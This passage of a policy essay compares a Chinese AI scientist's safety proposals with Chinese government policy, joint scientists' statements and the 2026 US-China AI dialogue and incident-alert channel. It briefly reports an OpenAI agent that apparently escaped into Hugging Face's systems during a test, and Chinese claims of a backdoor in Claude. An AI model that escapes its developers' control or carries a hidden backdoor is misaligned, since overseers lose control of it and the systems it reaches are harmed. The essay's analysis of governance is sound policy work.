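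This objection is awkward for Zhang because the phrase is the slogan of a statement he signed. In his favour, Chinese and Western scientists used it together at Oxford in a text that also warned of existential risk, so people from both sides can endorse the phrase and the warning together. They may not all have meant the same thing by them, though, and the looser Chinese wording at Oxford is a small sign of that.

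Dong still considers technical research and emergency plans essential, however countries define the risks, and thinks different systems of governance can learn from one another without a single global framework. This fits the hospital example fairly well, because two institutes can compare tests of hacking ability even if their governments disagree about whether hacking is the greatest danger.

The evidence that the scientists have influenced governments is suggestive at best. Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI* reports that before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury officials signalled that the two presidents would discuss cooperation on "security and threats from nonstate actors". The London meeting had chosen nearly the same subject a month earlier. In July, the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), from China's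 main AI conference, named threats from frontier AI to critical infrastructure. But Tsinghua AIR published the London text only on 27 May, after the presidents had met. Officials could have seen it sooner, or they could have developed the same concern by studying the same models.

On 30 April 2026, two signatories of IDAIS statements, Xue Lan and the physicist Max Tegmark, were at least able to speak at a public meeting that Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment finds that concern about AI safety can spread between different political systems, although it takes different forms in each.

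Scientists may have more influence by inventing ways to verify agreements than by signing statements. The Venice signatories pointed out that trusted methods of verification had let rival states make agreements before. Nuclear testing is one example. In 1958 experts from both Cold War blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear explosions, and in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes.

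## How his position compares with Chinese government policy

In October 2023, the month Zhang and his colleagues first met near Oxford, President Xi Jinping introduced China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles for international rules. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) reports that one principle was that AI should always remain under human control. Former vice foreign minister Fu Ying (2025) writes in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* that the initiative also favoured systems for testing and evaluating risks. In July 2025 China added a Global AI Governance Action Plan, whose thirteen points include open-source communities, computing infrastructure and risk assessment.

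### What Xi said in Shanghai

Xi set out the official position at more length on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He called for open innovation, safe and controllable AI, respect between civilisations, and global governance centred on the United Nations. On safety, he wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response, according to the full text in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. Near the end, he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures against loss of control.

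Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She was commenting in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of specialists' reactions to the conference, and is unsure that he meant what AI safety researchers usually mean by the term. A day earlier, the party's main theory journal had carried an essay that treated human control more broadly, as preserving people's judgement and power. By that definition, a country whose citizens let chatbots make every decision would have lost control even if every chatbot followed its instructions.

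Xi also encouraged open-source AI and celebrated the new World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founders signed the agreement during the conference. The organization will be based in Shanghai and is open to every country, but its main purpose is to help developing countries build, use and govern AI. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees it as an attempt to compete with the United States over the rules for AI and to get developing countries to use Chinese technology. She won't be convinced that it is making progress until a broader range of countries joins.

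### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. An official who promises *anquan* may mean that a model will not escape its developers' control, that hackers cannot break into it, or that it will not produce politically forbidden text. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations, which deal mainly with politically sensitive content, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. Zhang and an official who both use the word may therefore agree on less than they seem to.

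The context sometimes makes the meaning of *anquan* clear. In July 2024 the party's leaders called for a system to supervise AI *anquan* in a passage that also covered food and drug safety, biosecurity and disaster relief. They dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan reasonably concludes that they had large-scale threats to public safety in mind, although they did not say which ones.

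Official texts almost always pair *anquan* with development. Xi said in Shanghai that China gives the two equal weight, and he compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. But Chinese policy advisers often quote an older party phrase, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", which makes faster development a kind of security. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) describe how policy has cycled between control and growth since 2017, depending on how China sees its own technology and economy. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, thinks Chinese leaders treated the safety of large models as a distant concern while China's models lagged, and pay more attention now that those models are near the frontier.

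### Where Zhang agrees and where he has signed more

Zhang's proposals fit this policy well. He wants AI developed and governed at the same time, which is close to Xi's horse metaphor. He also proposes supervising models by grade and holding someone responsible for every agent. The chair's statement from the Shanghai conference includes similar measures: graded risk management and a way to trace what agents have done.

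Zhang and Beijing agree less closely on bloc politics. Xi urged countries to oppose stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above another's. For Beijing, this is partly a complaint about American restrictions on technology. Fu makes it openly, writing that US efforts to block China's progress have poisoned the atmosphere for cooperation. The complaint does not appear in Zhang's June 2024 essay or in the record of his speech that March. The Venice statement, which Zhang signed, would require less of Washington than Chinese officials do, because safety research can continue under export controls if it is separate from the rivalry.

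The larger differences are between government policy and the joint statements.

| Subject | Xi's speech and the chair's statement, July 2026 | Zhang's own proposals | Statements Zhang signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | No ban; leading companies should develop AI prudently | Red lines, including one on self-improvement without human approval | Prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support |
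| Testing | Monitoring, early warning and graded management | Graded supervision, with strict standards in medicine and driving | Legally required tests before release |
| Open-weight models | Encourage open source, in a responsible way | No specific rule | Delay the release of dangerous models; filter dangerous biology out of training data |
| Checks between countries | International crisis management and emergency response | Joint laboratories and common standards | Independent audits and, eventually, checks built into chips |

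A ban on superintelligence is the hardest of these proposals to reconcile with official policy, because China would have to give up a possible source of growth until scientists were satisfied that it was safe. The gap is smaller on testing. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed domestic safety commitments through an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry. These commitments are only promises, and Lu notes that China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models. Schaefer expects the government to step up testing before release, which would bring its policy closer to what the London signatories wanted.

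Chinese officials and the scientists disagree more directly about open models. At a panel in Paris in February 2025, Yoshua Bengio worried that criminals could misuse open-source AI. Fu answered that openness carries risks but lets people find and repair weaknesses sooner. An incident in 2026 gives her view some support. During a test, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Xiao writes that an open-source Chinese model helped contain it. However, open models would also help attackers.

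China also has commercial reasons to favour open models, since they are cheap and popular abroad and could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. It may still restrict some of them: Arcesati mentions media reports of possible limits on access, but it is unclear whether officials are worried about dangerous models or about losing know-how to foreigners. A limit meant to protect know-how could delay a release without making anyone safer.

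Audits and chip-based checks face distrust on both sides. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours exchanging methods for evaluating models, but says China would not accept compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US", according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). Chinese officials would probably see a monitoring device inside an American-designed chip as such a framework. Chinese authorities have already reported what they called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba responded by banning its staff from using it.

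### Two meanings of a shared good

Xi called AI the common wealth of humanity and said China wanted to provide "international public goods" in the field, by which he meant access to the technology. He promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, AI application centres with regional blocs such as the African Union, and a Chinese weather-warning system in 30 countries.

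The Venice signatories made a different claim, that AI safety is a global public good. Published safety research meets the economists' definition of a public good, but a place on a training course doesn't, because once one engineer takes it nobody else can. Spreading AI to poorer countries can also conflict with keeping it safe, since the quickest way to spread it is to release models that anyone can download, while the safest course may be to hold some of them back.

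Chinese experts had used the phrase in the scientists' sense before the Venice meeting. In July 2024 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a group of policy advisers published a report arguing that governments should pay for the results of safety research, such as tools for assessing risk, and share them widely. Xue was its lead drafter. So the scientists' meaning is familiar in Chinese policy circles, even though Xi used a similar phrase in Shanghai to mean something else.

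Many governments share his priorities. The organisers of a 2026 UN dialogue on AI governance collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

### How much influence scientists like Zhang have

In August 2024 The Economist's *Is Xi Jinping an AI doomer?* described a split in China's elite over AI. Some officials and advisers wanted faster development, including the science minister, Yin Hejun, and Zhu Songchun, the head of a state-backed programme to build artificial general intelligence. A group of scientists "with the Communist Party's ear" opposed them. The magazine considered Andrew Yao the most prominent of these, and named Zhang and Xue as others who thought AI might threaten the human race.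 It also reported that most of China's security officials saw falling behind America as the bigger danger, and that the disagreements had pushed a planned AI law off the government's agenda. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* describes other doubters, whose worries include jobs and wasted money.

Scientists in China have channels for influencing government policy. Sheehan explains that academics fill government advisory bodies and that officials consult them on policy, while technology executives have less say than in the United States. The best-documented channel is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which China presents as its equivalent of the British and American AI safety institutes.

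Singer and colleagues trace the origins of China's network of AI safety institutions. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and a few well-connected Chinese experts began to want a counterpart. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea in a discussion with Max Tegmark. A month later, the party called for a system to supervise AI safety, and rival institutions in Beijing and Shanghai started competing for the role. The founders eventually joined existing institutions in a network, so the government didn't have to choose one of them. They launched it in Paris in February 2025.

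Zhang does not appear to have had a part in this. Singer and colleagues profile four notable figures who helped build the association: Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They mention Zhang only as a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment of the evidence led by Bengio. He is an academic member of the Tsinghua institute that co-hosted the Paris launch, but this is a weak connection.

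There are also reasons to be sceptical of the association. In June 2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, and it did not test models itself, although some of its members did. Its website was only in English. Safety comes before development in its English name but after it in its Chinese name. Singer and colleagues think the government backs the association mainly to have a part in global discussions. China had a similar reason to sign the Bletchley declaration, since its officials fear exclusion from international rules.

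The party also lectures its own members about AI safety, which suggests that its image abroad is not its only concern. The Economist cites a study guide for party officials, reportedly edited by Xi, that told them to abandon growth that comes at the expense of safety and to regulate before harm occurs. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Xi repeated all three calls in Shanghai the following year.

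Judging by the dates, Zhang often seems to say what policy already allows. In 2021, two years before the Oxford meeting, an expert committee of the science ministry wrote that AI must always be under human control. China began requiring labels on synthetic content in 2022, and Zhang proposed labelling AI-generated agents in 2024. The clearest exception is his signing of the superintelligence statement. He kept his title at Tsinghua after signing it and the later London statement, so Chinese scientists evidently have some room to go beyond policy in international texts. Tolerating this does the government little harm and may help its reputation.

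There is decent evidence that the group as a whole has influenced policy, but much less that Zhang himself has. Xi wrote Yao a letter of praise, and Xue chaired the committee behind the 2021 document. No comparable evidence links Zhang to a particular decision, and the influence of his own proposals would be the hardest to trace because they are so close to what the government was already doing.

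### The official talks

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year the two governments agreed on the importance of keeping nuclear weapons under human control. They held no further official AI dialogue in the two years after the Geneva talks. At their Beijing summit of 13–15 May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected talks within four to eight weeks.

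They took about four months. Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, and the two sides discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. The same round covered tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment. Either side could therefore hold back on AI to gain something on tariffs, which makes the talks an awkward setting for anyone who wants safety kept apart from rivalry.

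A few days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the dialogue would cover the risks and benefits of AI and that the next round would be in November. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, and the name is unrelated to the ban that Zhang endorsed.

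Former American officials say the talks also give the United States useful insight into China's advances and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials who read this may disclose less.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In May he said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. The London statement covers both subjects, and the alert channel resembles the Venice proposal for national authorities to report incidents to one another.

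The London text was published too late for the May agreement, but officials could have drawn on it, along with many other sources, for the autumn talks. On 12 May, before the summit began, Xiao had suggested a way to communicate about AI incidents, and several other Chinese experts made similar proposals that week. She says such ideas were already being discussed in the scientists' dialogues, among other places, and thinks the main obstacle is political.

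Neither government has announced the more demanding measures in the London statement, such as a legal compact, a rule for delaying dangerous models or mandatory screening of DNA orders. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Even the alert channel is unfinished. As of 17 November, the next round of talks had not yet taken place, and officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It was unclear who in Beijing would call whom in Washington if a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American hospital, or how serious the break-in would have to be to warrant a call.
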